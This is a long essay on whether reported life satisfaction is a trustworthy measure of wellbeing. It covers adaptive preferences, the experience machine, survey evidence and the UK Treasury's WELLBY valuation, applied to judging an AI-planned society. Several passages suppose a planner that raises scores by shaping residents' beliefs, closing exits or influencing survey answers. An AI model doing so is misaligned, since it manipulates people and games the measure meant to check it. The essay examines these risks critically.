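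The survey asked the widows about their health, so it cannot show that they were satisfied with their lives. A woman may think that she is healthy and that her life is miserable. The case is still relevant because a doctor can check someone's health, and if people misjudge even that, they might misjudge their lives as a whole by more. But showing that the widows were wrong would require examining the same women, and the figures only compare their answers with what is known about widows in general.

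The two groups may also have differed in age. According to Jensen's *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, Indian husbands are about six years older than their wives, and widowers remarry more often than widows. Men who were still widowers in 1944 may have been too old or ill to remarry, whereas many widows were probably younger and healthier. This could explain part of the gap, but 43 percentage points is a large difference. The absence of "indifferent" answers among the widows is also suspicious. Some people in any village feel so-so, and a figure of zero suggests that interviewers put the question to women differently, or that a male relative answered for them.

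The evidence that Indian women in general were worse off than men is much better. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's. Women and girls got less food and medical care than men and boys, and died at higher rates below the age of 35. In the 2004 National Sample Survey, older widows had about 13% more recorded illness than older widowers, so whatever kept the widows of Singur from reporting poor health was not permanent.

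### From sour grapes to small mercies

The philosophical argument does not depend on Singur. The social theorist Jon Elster set out a version of it in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. The fox stops wanting the grapes without noticing the change, unlike a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less. The fox's indifference suggests that having no grapes isn't bad, but the fox only stopped wanting them because it couldn't have them, so its indifference is a poor justification for keeping them out of reach.

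Elster's fox had at least seen the grapes. Sen extends the argument to people who may not know what they are missing, or who believe that others deserve more. It then goes roughly as follows:

1. People who are deprived for a long time come to hope for less. They get used to inequality, see no prospect of change or accept the existing order as legitimate, and hoping for less spares them disappointment.
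2. People judge how satisfied they are partly by comparing what they have with what they hope for.
3. Deprivation therefore lowers their satisfaction by less than it would if their hopes had stayed the same.
4. So a satisfied answer does not rule out serious deprivation.

In a crude formula, people answer 7 when their lives match their hopes, and lose a point for each point by which their lives fall short. A woman whose circumstances rate 3 and who hopes for 3 answers 7. Her neighbour, whose circumstances rate 7 but who hopes for 9, answers 5. Even partial adaptation can mislead. If the first woman hoped for 5, she would also answer 5, and nobody could tell from the answers that her circumstances were worse than her neighbour's.

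This is adaptation rather than rescaling, because the woman really is satisfied. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) asks us to imagine someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but content because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable but denies that it is all that matters, and he thinks such a person cannot be doing well. A hedonist would have to say that the person is doing well, at least if they feel as good as they say.

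Low expectations can also make the deprivation worse. According to Sen, a person who gives little weight to their own interests tends to get a worse deal within the family. Sen cites a study by Maria Mies in which women in Narsapur made lace for the world market but saw it as a spare-time activity rather than real work, and so could not bargain for a fair wage. A planner that directed help to whoever complained most would overlook these women.

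Some people may be answering a different question from the one they were asked. Other researchers have observed that a typical woman in rural India, asked about her personal welfare, may find the question unintelligible or answer for her family. If so, a woman who eats last could report a life satisfaction of 8 because her sons are well fed. Sen still thinks she has a welfare of her own, since hunger harms her whatever she thinks of it.

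In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. In one of her examples, village women in Andhra Pradesh without clean water or electricity did not think their situation was bad, because they had never known another. After a programme to raise their awareness, they became much more discontented and demanded water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. A satisfaction survey taken then would have counted against the programme.

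But the women may have preferred clean water all along and not known that they could get it, in which case their preferences were not distorted. As Sen points out, people can learn to be happy without something and still value it. The contented patients, for example, still wanted a cure. On this reading, the villagers needed information more than new values, and surveyors could have found out what they wanted by asking whether they would like a tap.

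### Whether deprived people do report high satisfaction

Kahneman argued against complete adaptation on the grounds that people in richer countries report more satisfaction than people in poorer ones, and his argument applies here too. In the 2022 World Happiness Report, no country with an income below $4,500 per head averaged more than 5.5 on the Cantril ladder, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7. Proto and Rustichini (2013) found in *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction* that satisfaction clearly rises with income up to about $15,000 per head. People in the poorest countries were over 12% less likely to give the highest answer than people in countries with about that income.

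Within a population, poorer people also tend to report less satisfaction. In the sample for *Conceptual Referents, Personality Traits and Income-Happiness Relationship*, over 60% of people in the two poorest fifths were dissatisfied with their lives, compared with 27% of the richest fifth. Still, around three in ten of the poorer people were satisfied. Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener interviewed 83 slum dwellers, sex workers and homeless people in Calcutta for a study published in 2001. The interviewees' average life satisfaction was 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 3, just below neutral but perhaps higher than most outsiders would expect.

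So reported satisfaction does reflect a good deal of deprivation, but it might not reflect all of it, because the argument from adaptive preferences holds even if hopes fall only somewhat. National averages also cannot settle Sen's case, which concerns people worse off than others in the same house. And the relationship with income depends on which survey question is used. The latest round of the World Values Survey used a life satisfaction question instead of the ladder question, and its country averages had no significant relationship with income.

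### High scores with little money

That last result comes from *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024), which mainly studies people whom the big international surveys rarely reach. The researchers interviewed 2,966 people, many of them Indigenous, at 19 sites in 18 countries. All lived in rural communities that depend on farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Only 64% of households had received any cash during the study period, so the researchers estimated wealth by adding up the market price of bought goods such as cooking pots, phones and motorbikes.

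Life satisfaction averaged 6.8 out of 10, although most sites had estimated incomes below $1,000 a year per person. Four sites averaged more than 8, which is as high as the richest countries. The sites varied a lot, as this selection shows:

| Community | Life satisfaction | Bought goods per person |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers, western highlands of Guatemala | 8.6 | $560 |
| River dwellers, Juruá River, Brazil | 8.4 | $232 |
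| Tibetans, Shangri-la county, China | 7.9 | $3,149 |
| Tsimane', Bolivia | 6.3 | $141 |
| Mongolians, Ordos Desert, China | 5.3 | $4,376 |
| Farmers, Chiredzi, Zimbabwe | 5.1 | $4 |

The community with the most goods was among the least satisfied. Across all the sites, satisfaction rose with wealth, but household wealth explained only about 5% of the differences in satisfaction between individuals. Wealth and village together explained 35%. Where people lived therefore mattered much more than money, and Galbraith and colleagues suggest social support, trust and contact with nature as possible reasons.

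On this view, the contented people in the study have little money but are not badly deprived, and their answers are accurate. Other research gives this some support. *Happy without money*, an earlier study of communities that barely use money in two countries, found the highest satisfaction where people used it least, and three separate measures of wellbeing showed the same pattern. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites fieldwork in which Inuit, Maasai and Amish people reported high satisfaction, and the most traditional Maasai group reported the highest.

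There are reasons for caution about the numbers. The life satisfaction question gets higher answers than the ladder, by about a point in recent surveys of the same countries, so part of the contrast with Gallup comes from the wording. Where people live seems to matter too. All five communities that averaged 8 or more are in Latin America, and all six in sub-Saharan Africa averaged below 6. This could reflect better lives, but also regional habits in answering surveys. (The African communities were also very poor even by the standards of the study.)

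A more serious problem is that the researchers surveyed only household heads, whom they defined as people with the authority to allocate the household's labour and resources. They aimed for a balance of men and women, but a daughter-in-law or dependent widow without that authority, the kind of person Sen worries about most, would not have been asked. The study also compares reported satisfaction to wealth rather than to hunger, illness or child deaths, and Galbraith and colleagues acknowledge that some of the communities struggle to meet basic needs. The study is strong evidence that people can be satisfied without much money, but it can't be used to identify which of the satisfied people were going without something more important.

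### Who may doubt a contented person

Telling a Guatemalan farmer that his life satisfaction score of 8.6 doesn't count would be insulting, and quite possibly wrong. Outsiders who discount such answers are usually richer and more powerful than the people they doubt. Few of them ask whether a satisfied banker has adapted to long hours and a life without friends. A student at Pomona College raised a similar objection to the Singur example, suggesting that perhaps the widows had other priorities and were not mistaken about their needs.

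Sen and Nussbaum reply that public policy should be concerned with capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of the community. People need not use their capabilities. If the state makes sure that a woman can get enough to eat, she is still free to fast. This avoids coercion, but as the Pomona notes point out, a woman who believes that her sons deserve the food more than she does will go on giving it to them.

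In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader tries to say when outsiders have grounds for doubt. Khader treats a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we have reason to believe they would give it up if their conditions improved and they had a chance to think it over.

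A widow who thinks she deserves only one meal a day probably meets all three. But a widow who eats little so that her son will keep her in the house may have no such belief. She is making the best of bad options and would eat more if she had somewhere else to live. Khader thinks that many supposedly adaptive preferences are bargains of this kind, and that deprived people are usually capable of running their own lives. Even when all three conditions seem to hold, outsiders should treat this as a reason to talk with the person, not to overrule them.

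Khader's approach is a sensible guide for aid workers, who can talk to the widow. It is harder to apply to a forecast, because there is nobody to talk to yet. It also requires some account of flourishing, though a minimal one would do. However strange life in 2080 may be, hunger and early child deaths would count against a plan, and a model can forecast both without relying on anyone's reported feelings.

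### Sumner's two conditions

L. W. Sumner's answer, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), is that people are well off when they are happy with their lives by their own standards, but only if their happiness is authentic. Authentic happiness must be informed and autonomous. This account needs no list of things that are good for everyone. A report of satisfaction is good evidence of wellbeing only when the person is telling the truth and their happiness is authentic.

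Satisfaction is informed if it doesn't depend on ignorance or error about one's own life. Sumner does not require people to know everything. A fact is relevant only if learning it would change how the person feels about their life. If a villager without electricity finds out how city people live and is as satisfied as before, her ignorance did not matter. If she becomes furious, it did. The person's own reaction decides, so an outsider cannot disqualify her answer by pointing to facts that she doesn't care about. (Satisfaction based on false beliefs raises further problems, which the experience machine brings out.)

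Sumner responds to Sen's contented poor by requiring that satisfaction be autonomous, meaning that the standards behind it are the person's own. Poor people may know all about how richer people live and still be satisfied, because they were taught that people like them should not expect such things. Upbringing shapes everyone's standards, but autonomy requires an upbringing that leaves people able to examine their values critically and revise them. Indoctrination and rigid social roles prevent this. Asking people whether they endorse their values is not enough to establish autonomy, because successfully indoctrinated people would say yes.

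Sumner presumes that people are right about their own lives unless there is a specific reason to think they are uninformed or not autonomous. In either case, we lose our reason to trust their report of being content, but we don't learn that they are badly off, and outsiders' judgement does not replace their own.

Sumner's theory handles the Guatemalan farmer well. If he has worked in the city, thought about it and gone home, we can accept his rating of 8.6. The theory is less helpful for the widow who has learned to expect one meal a day. Her satisfaction isn't autonomous, so we learn little from her answer. We would need to know how she would feel about her life if she had grown up differently, and we can't interview that version of her. Sen doesn't need to know this, because he can point to the fact that she is underfed.

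### Growing up inside the plan

Suppose a planner has designed a city's schools, news and customs, and people born there rate their life satisfaction at 8. One group does all the cleaning and never holds public office, and its members also give a rating of 8.

Interviewers could test part of the first condition. They could show a random half of the sample how people live in other cities and which alternatives the planner rejected, then ask everyone the usual question. If the group who saw this material averaged 6 and the rest averaged 8, ignorance would account for two points of the higher score. The result would depend on what the interviewers showed and how fairly, so somebody other than the planner would have to choose the material. A temporary shock could also lower the answers, so it would be worth asking again a year later.

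No survey could test autonomy so directly, because the comparison would require raising some of the city's children differently. Evaluators would have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the schools teach objections to the city's way of life, whether cleaners' children sometimes refuse to become cleaners, and what happens to them if they do. A lack of complaints would prove little, since, as Sen observes, unequal arrangements often last because the people at the bottom accept them as legitimate.

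Another sign, according to Elster, is that someone is free to do something else and still wants what they have, because necessity then can't explain the want. Residents' satisfaction would therefore be more credible if the gate were open and they knew they had somewhere to go. But the colostomy study suggests that the hope of leaving might lower satisfaction. If it does, a planner that closed the gate to raise the score would also remove one of the few signs that the score could be trusted.

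It is also unclear who should do the checking. The planner has the most information about how the residents came by their values, but it would be judging its own plan. The residents would be using the standards that are in doubt. Today's evaluators could read the curriculum before the plan begins and reject one that forbids criticism. This is probably the most useful check available at that stage, and it would catch crude propaganda. It would be less reliable for anything subtler, because the evaluators' own upbringing shaped their standards, and they might mistake an unfamiliar way of life for indoctrination.

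People who had moved into or out of the city would be better placed to judge, although they differ from people who stay. Evaluators could consult them only if some societies remained outside the plan.

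## The experience machine

The cleaners in the planned city at least know what their own lives are like, but people can also be satisfied because they are wrong about their lives. Philosophers usually discuss this using an imaginary machine. Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asks us to suppose that neuropsychologists could give us any experience we wanted by stimulating our brains. We would float in a tank with electrodes on our heads, unaware of the tank and convinced that we were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years we would come out briefly to choose our next experiences from a large library. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after others.

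Nozick expects us to refuse, and gives three reasons:

1. We want to do things, and not only to feel as if we were doing them.
2. We want to be a certain sort of person. Someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind nor witty, because there is nothing that he is like.
3. The machine confines us to a world that people have made, and cuts us off from any deeper reality.

Better machines might resolve some of these complaints. Nozick imagines one that turns us into whatever person we would like to be, and another that brings about whatever results we would have achieved in the world. He thinks we would still object that the machines were living our lives for us. In his 1989 version, people plug in for the rest of their lives and forget that they chose to.

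### From pleasure to satisfaction

Most philosophers have used the machine against hedonism, since it seems to show that we want more from life than pleasure. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. Plugging in would not be the best thing for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be the best thing for a person.
3. So hedonism is false.

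In Bramble's reading, Nozick doesn't argue for the first premise. His question about whether we would plug in is meant only to make us notice that we already believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that other philosophers treat people's refusal as evidence. They argue that if most people care about reality for its own sake, the best explanation is that reality is good for us. This argument fails if something else explains the refusal better.

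A similar argument applies to the theory that wellbeing consists in being satisfied with one's life:

1. A person whom the machine deceives for life does not have the best possible life.
2. If wellbeing consists in feeling satisfied with one's life, she does, because the machine can make her completely satisfied.
3. So wellbeing does not consist in feeling satisfied with one's life.

*Life satisfaction and its discontents*, by the philosopher Michael Plant, argues that Nozick's objection to hedonism also applies to life satisfaction, which some people prefer because they think it escapes the objection. The machine can produce any state of mind, including the belief that one's life could not be going better.

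There is an important difference between the two arguments, though. Suppose a woman wants above all to write a great novel. The machine gives her the experience of writing one, and she rates her life 10. Her pleasure is as real as anyone's. But her satisfaction is a judgement about her life, and the judgement is mistaken, because there is no novel. If someone told her the truth, she would still have had years of pleasure, but she might now rate those same years 2. (Part of the drop might be shock, and wear off.)

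A hedonist can agree that the woman's answer of 10 was wrong by her own standards. To reach that conclusion, we only have to apply those standards to what actually happened. We don't have to reject hedonism by claiming that something besides pleasure is good for her.

### The deceived businessman

A person can be satisfied with a life built on deception even without an experience machine. Shelly Kagan's example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a businessman who is happy because his family love him and his colleagues and community respect him. In a second version of his life, everything feels the same to him, but all these people are pretending for their own gain. He would report the same life satisfaction in both lives, but most of us think the first is better.

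Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgements distort such comparisons. We may prefer a life in the real world to a life in a tank because only the first does some good for others, which has nothing to do with the person's own wellbeing. This worry is reasonable for the machine but less convincing in the businessman's case, since he may run his firm equally well in both lives.

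Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, raise a different worry, which they call the freebie problem. In comparisons like Kagan's, choosing the true life means giving up nothing. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that truth matters should choose it, so the choice reveals little about how much truth matters. This reasoning would be enough to decide between two plans with the same forecast score, but it would not help evaluators choose between an honest city that scored 7 and a deceived one that scored 9.

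### What people choose

Until about 2010, many philosophers thought the experience machine decisively refuted hedonism. Then some of them began to test whether people refuse to plug in for the reasons Nozick gave.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the story. Three groups of 24 students read that their whole lives so far had been a simulation and that they could now unplug. The first group read nothing about their real lives, the second read that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and the third read that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

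Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked people to choose whether a stranger called Boris should spend the rest of his life in an experience machine or in reality. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in each, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated the survey with the main change that Boris would be equally happy either way.

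In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill that provides pleasant experiences. In two surveys reported in *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked Americans to imagine that they had already tried a machine and found it far more enjoyable than ordinary life. In the second survey, respondents also had to imagine that all their family and friends had moved into machines of their own.

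| Study | Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2014 | Enter Nozick's original machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven, 2018 | Enter the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven, 2018 | Take the pill | 53% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Stay in the machine, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Stay in the machine, real life in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Stay in the machine, real life in Monaco | 50% |
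| Weijers, 2014 | Machine for Boris, much more enjoyable | 55% |
| Rowland, 2017 | Machine for Boris, equally happy | 10% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Enter the machine after trying it | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, family and friends already in machines | 68% |

De Brigard explains the students' answers by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded students at random with a mug or a chocolate bar and let them swap. About half must have received the one they liked less, but only about 10% swapped. If people are this reluctant to exchange a mug, they may well be reluctant to exchange their whole lives, and refuse the machine for that reason rather than because it isn't real.

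Status quo bias is probably part of the explanation but not all of it. In the original story, 84% chose reality, which they already had. If they cared only about keeping what they had, about 84% should have stayed in the machine when the story was reversed, but only 46% did when they knew nothing about their real lives. The samples were also small. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of that group wanted to return to reality, compared with 50% of those told they had a life in Monaco. With 24 students in each group, that is a difference of one student.

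Some of the students may have had a good reason to stay in the machine, since leaving would have meant leaving everyone they knew. The 2018 surveys support this explanation. The share who accepted the machine rose from 42% of 140 people to 68% of 101 once family and friends had gone in. Respondents would have met only simulated versions of these people inside, so they apparently rejected reality because it had become lonely. De Brigard still doubts that reality matters to people in itself. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as an explanation and points to users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning there.

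Many people also don't accept the terms of the story. They worry that the machine will break down or that they have children to look after, although Nozick tells them to ignore such problems. In the 2014 survey, 34% of those who refused the original machine (about 22 of 66) gave reasons of this kind. Without them, 44 people still refused and 13 accepted, so disbelief weakens Nozick's result but doesn't reverse it. Philosophers did no better in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, where 46% of those who chose reality misread the story in a similar way, compared with 39% of other people.

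Rowland points out that even the 55% who chose the machine for Boris may not be hedonists, since they could think that reality is good for him but that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Hedonism implies that reality has no value in itself, so a more relevant test is whether people still choose reality when both lives are equally happy. In Rowland's survey, 73 out of 81 did. The survey did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious flaw. But Rowland also asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. The freebie problem remains, so the result suggests only that most people give reality some weight, though possibly not much.

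There is little evidence from outside the West. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, K. Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides constant pleasure without simulating a world. Only 5.3% of participants called this a good future that we should try to achieve. The question goes somewhat beyond wellbeing, because people may want a future to contain more than contented individuals, but it is close to the one that evaluators of a planned society would face. A plan for such a future would presumably score very well on reported happiness.

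### Replies from defenders of pleasure

Some hedonists admit that the machine seems bad for us but try to explain the impression away. Matthew Silverstein argues that our intuitions about wellbeing follow our desires, and that we have learned to want contact with reality because people who want it tend to end up happier. Wanting happiness itself tends to backfire, so the desire for happiness weakens. Roger Crisp offers an evolutionary explanation, in which early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who valued achievement for its own sake hunted better and earned a larger share of the food. We would have inherited these attitudes whether or not truth and achievement are good for us.

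Bramble, who is also a hedonist, objects that neither explanation shows how wanting something for oneself turns into the belief that it is good for people in general. Bramble also finds the first premise highly intuitive without having the desires that are supposed to produce that intuition. And if we should ignore every intuition that helped our ancestors survive, it isn't clear which ones would be left. This last objection seems the most serious, because evolution can presumably also explain why we think pleasure is good. Crisp's account gives us a reason to be less confident in our judgment about the machine, but not much of a reason to become hedonists.

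Other replies accept that plugging in would be bad for us but deny that hedonism recommends it. Fred Feldman proposes that pleasure counts for more when we take it in something true, which makes the businessman better off in his first life. Bramble suggests that a machine might be unable to provide the full pleasures of love and friendship, because simulated people would lack the subtlety of real ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this contradicts the thought experiment, since Nozick's machine can by definition make us feel loved. Bramble concedes that his reply works only if the missing pleasures are worth more than everything else the machine offers.

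Hedonists also have a good example, from Derek Parfit. You meet a stranger with cancer on a train and hope very much that he recovers. He dies, and you never hear about it. It is hard to believe that his death makes your life worse, which suggests that facts we never learn can't harm us. But the businessman's case is different because his wife and children make up most of his life, whereas the stranger was never part of yours.

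None of these replies would make the satisfaction score a reliable test. Evolution may have given the woman in the machine her wish to write a novel, but she still uses that wish to rate her life. If Feldman is right, the value of her pleasure depends on whether the novel exists, but she would answer 10 either way.

### Whether satisfaction could be what wellbeing is

So far, we have treated life satisfaction mostly as a sign of wellbeing. Another view is that wellbeing is life satisfaction, in which case an honest score can't be wrong about it. In *Can I Get A Little Less Life Satisfaction, Please?*, Plant (2023) explains that this view is attractive because it lets people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* gives the example of a painter who is poor and miserable but firmly believes that painting is the best life for her. A hedonist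 has to say that she would be better off as a cheerful accountant, while a life satisfaction theorist can accept her own judgment.

Plant argues in both papers that this is really a form of desire theory:

1. Some satisfied desires don't make life better. Parfit imagines someone who gets addicted to a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful, craves it every morning and always has enough. This person satisfies an extra strong desire every day and is no better off.
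2. A desire theorist can explain this by counting only global desires, which are about one's life as a whole. Most people don't want to live as addicts.
3. To judge how our lives are going overall, we compare them with how we want them to go overall.
4. So satisfaction with life and satisfied global desires come to the same thing.

The woman in the machine seems to be a counterexample to the last step, because she is satisfied with her life but her desire to write a great novel is not satisfied. The philosopher Daniel Haybron says that desire theories are about getting what we want, while life satisfaction theories are about thinking that we are getting it. Plant replies that both theories come in both forms. One desire theory requires only that we believe we have what we want, and Sumner's life satisfaction theory requires satisfaction to be informed and autonomous. This is a fair reply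 about how to classify the theories, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to rely on surveys. A survey measures whether people think they are getting what they want, and the machine counts against theories on which thinking so is enough.

Plant rejects the theory in either form, for two reasons. The first is that it makes wellbeing a matter of whim. Suppose you decided yesterday that all that matters in life is having studied some philosophy, which you have. Your life was then going as well as possible. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England, and your life could not be going worse, although nothing except your opinion has changed. A government that believed the theory could leave everyone's income and health as they were and encourage people to take a rosier view. (Plant claims to have decided to judge his own life as going maximally well, as a cheap precaution in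 case the theory is true.)

Second, the theory leaves out too many creatures. A dog or a baby can suffer, but presumably neither can assess its life as a whole. If wellbeing consists in that assessment, setting a dog on fire doesn't make it worse off.

Perhaps the best response to the charge of whim is that people can't become satisfied just by deciding to. Few of us could sincerely believe that our lives are perfect because we once took a philosophy course. Plant answers with the case of a gay man from a very religious family who cannot shake the belief that his relationships are wrong, though he would like to. If sincere judgements are decisive, his life is going badly, which seems unfair to him. But Sumner's condition of autonomy deals with this fairly well, since the man has examined the standard that his upbringing gave him and does not accept it. Defenders would still have to accept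 the odd result that someone could live well by being sincerely delighted that Paris is the capital of France, though there may be no such people.

The dog is a harder problem. Defenders could say that wellbeing is pleasure for animals and babies, but life satisfaction for adults. They would then have to explain why pleasure stops being good for a child once she is old enough to assess her life, and it is hard to see how they could.

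### With and without the machine

If Nozick is right, evaluators need to know whether the residents' beliefs about their lives are true, as well as the forecast score. They could ask for a second forecast of what residents would answer after learning everything the planner knows about their lives. If the average fell from 10 to 2, the plan would depend on deception. This test would detect the deception in the businessman's case, but it would miss some others, since some people might learn the truth and not care.

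If Nozick is wrong and only pleasure matters, false beliefs are harmless as long as they feel good, but the life satisfaction score would still be a doubtful guide. Plant points out that, for a hedonist, feeling satisfied with one's life is just one pleasant state among many, and counting it alone would be like counting only how happy people are on Tuesdays. The unemployed Germans rated their lives two and a half points lower than people with jobs did, though their days were about as pleasant.

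A planner that searched for high satisfaction scores could get them without building Nozick's machine. It would only have to influence a survey answer that takes 30 seconds to give, which is easier than keeping people blissful around the clock. Residents could be bored and anxious all day and still answer 10 if something had convinced them that their lives were going perfectly. Even someone who would happily enter the machine should reject that plan, because it doesn't provide the machine's pleasant experiences.

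## Forecasting the score: the UK Treasury's method and language models

British officials already judge some plans by forecasting how people will rate their life satisfaction. Government departments that want to spend significant public money must follow the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), a guide to comparing the costs and benefits of different options. One unit it offers for measuring benefits is the WELLBY, or wellbeing year, which is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains how to count WELLBYs and convert them into pounds. The Treasury wrote it for projects such as youth programmes and flood defences, but approving an AI-planned society by its forecast score would require much the same calculations.

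### What one point is worth

Suppose a programme would raise the life satisfaction of 10,000 people by 0.3 points for two years. That makes 0.3 × 10,000 × 2 = 6,000 WELLBYs. HM Treasury values each one at £13,000 in 2019 prices, so the benefit comes to £78 million, which officials can compare with the cost. (Strictly, it comes to about £77.4 million, because the Treasury discounts later wellbeing by 1.5% a year.)

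The £13,000 is the midpoint between two estimates. The lower one starts from the value that the government already put on a QALY, a year of life in full health:

1. A QALY is worth £70,158 in 2019 prices.
2. People with no health problems rate their life satisfaction at about 8 on average.
3. A life that a person rates at 1 is about as bad as being dead.
4. A QALY therefore equals a difference of 8 − 1 = 7 points for a year, and one point is worth £70,158/7 = £10,023.

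The third step is close to guesswork. In a small British study, people put the level at which life is no better than death at about 2. But far more people give answers of 2 or lower than take their own lives, so the Treasury chose 1. A point would be worth £11,693 if it had chosen 2, and £8,770 if it had chosen 0.

The higher estimate is the extra income needed to raise satisfaction by one point. It uses a study by the economist Daniel Fujiwara, in which satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so every doubling of income adds the same amount. The coefficient is 1.96 on the 0 to 10 scale. For someone on average earnings of £30,673, one more pound adds 1.96/30,673 of a point, so at that rate a whole point takes £30,673/1.96 = £15,649.

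A coefficient of 1.96 means that doubling a person's income adds almost 1.4 points to their life satisfaction. That seems large compared with the American figures, although both could be right if people care about being richer than their neighbours. HM Treasury warns that the values are very sensitive to the coefficient. If extra income had half the effect, a point would be worth twice as much money.

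The standard value has been £13,000 since 2021, and the OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* still gave that figure in December 2025. Analysts adjust it for inflation and economic growth, and the CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, calculates an adjusted value of £15,920 in 2024 prices. At that value, the programme's benefit would be about £95.5 million.

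### What stops a high number from deciding

Before the programme could be approved on a forecast benefit of £78 million, analysts would need good evidence that it would cause the 0.3-point rise. HM Treasury has most confidence in randomised trials and in natural experiments, where chance or a rule change affects some people and not others. It has almost no confidence in very small trials of trivial interventions. Analysts must also estimate how long the effect would last, allowing for adaptation, and must not count the same benefit in both WELLBYs and QALYs.

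They should also expect to be too optimistic. In one of the Treasury's examples, 80% of participants completed earlier versions of a youth programme. The new version is for a different group of young people, so the analyst assumes that only 40% will complete it, which halves the forecast benefit.

Even then, UK government officials also have to consider who gains and who loses, what might go wrong, and benefits that they cannot express in money. They are not allowed to reject a proposal just because its ratio of benefits to costs is below some threshold. This is quite different from a rule such as "approve any plan that scores 7.5", which considers only the score.

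HM Treasury considers the method less appropriate if the change "has not already taken place in some form", because there would be no survey data to use. Of the method's safeguards, this one matters most for AI-planned futures. The 2026 *Green Book* likewise explains that wellbeing values come from "previous experiences, not predictions". Officials still predict a new programme's effects, but they base the prediction on what happened to people in similar situations.

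### What adding points assumes

The 6,000 WELLBYs could also come from a programme that raised 9,000 people by one point and lowered the other 1,000 by six. The total would still be (9,000 − 6,000) × 2 = 6,000, so the total can hide a badly off minority just as the mean can.

Adding points in this way requires two assumptions, which HM Treasury states. The first is that the steps are equal, so going from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8. The second is that a step means the same for everybody.

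Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in 2019 that almost any finding from such scales can be reversed if the steps are unequal in the right way. Take two futures:

- In future A, everyone answers 7.
- In future B, 60% of people answer 10 and 40% answer 3.

B has the higher average, at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2. But the answers give only the order of the levels, not the distances between them. Suppose that latent satisfaction is the square root of the number people report. Everyone in A then has a latent satisfaction of √7 ≈ 2.65, while the average in B is 0.6 × √10 + 0.4 × √3 ≈ 2.59, so A is better. On this scale, steps near the bottom are larger than steps near the top, and falling from 7 to 3 lowers latent satisfaction almost twice as much as rising from 7 to 10 raises it.

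Unequal steps can't reverse every comparison. If the unluckier 40% in B answered 7 instead of 3, nobody would be worse off than in A, and B would have the higher average however we spaced the numbers. Comparing medians would avoid the problem, since the middle person stays in the middle whatever the spacing. But the median in B would stay at 10 even if the unluckier 40% answered 0.

### How unequal the steps are

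Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, try to find out how much this matters in practice. They score a scale's unevenness from 0, where all the steps are equal, to 1, where a single step covers the whole distance from bottom to top. The square-root scale scores about 0.25. In their experiments, many people used scales evenly or nearly so, and very uneven use was rare.

They then reanalysed 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, which contained more than 28,000 estimates of how factors such as unemployment relate to people's answers. About 60% of the results could reverse under some spacing of the steps, but only about 25% could reverse under a spacing that the experiments made plausible. Precise estimates and results from natural experiments were harder to reverse. This is a fairly good reply to Bond and Lang, because most findings hold under any spacing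 that people are likely to use.

The reply is weaker for the sizes of effects than for their signs. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the effects of unemployment and income usually kept their signs, but that their relative sizes changed a lot even when the steps between points on the scale were only mildly uneven. A planner would often have to compare such sizes, for example when weighing more income against fewer jobs. The Treasury's higher estimate of the value of a point also relies on such a comparison, because it depends on how strongly income affects satisfaction.

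The reply also doesn't establish that future B is better. A would equal B if each step between 3 and 7 were worth about 1.05 points and each step between 7 and 10 about 0.93. On Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, this unevenness is less than 0.02, far below that of the square-root scale. Evaluators should therefore treat A and B as too close to call. If B had 70% of people at 10 and 30% at 3, its average would be 7.9, and it would beat A even on the square-root scale, by 2.73 to 2.65.

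### Whether a point means the same for everyone

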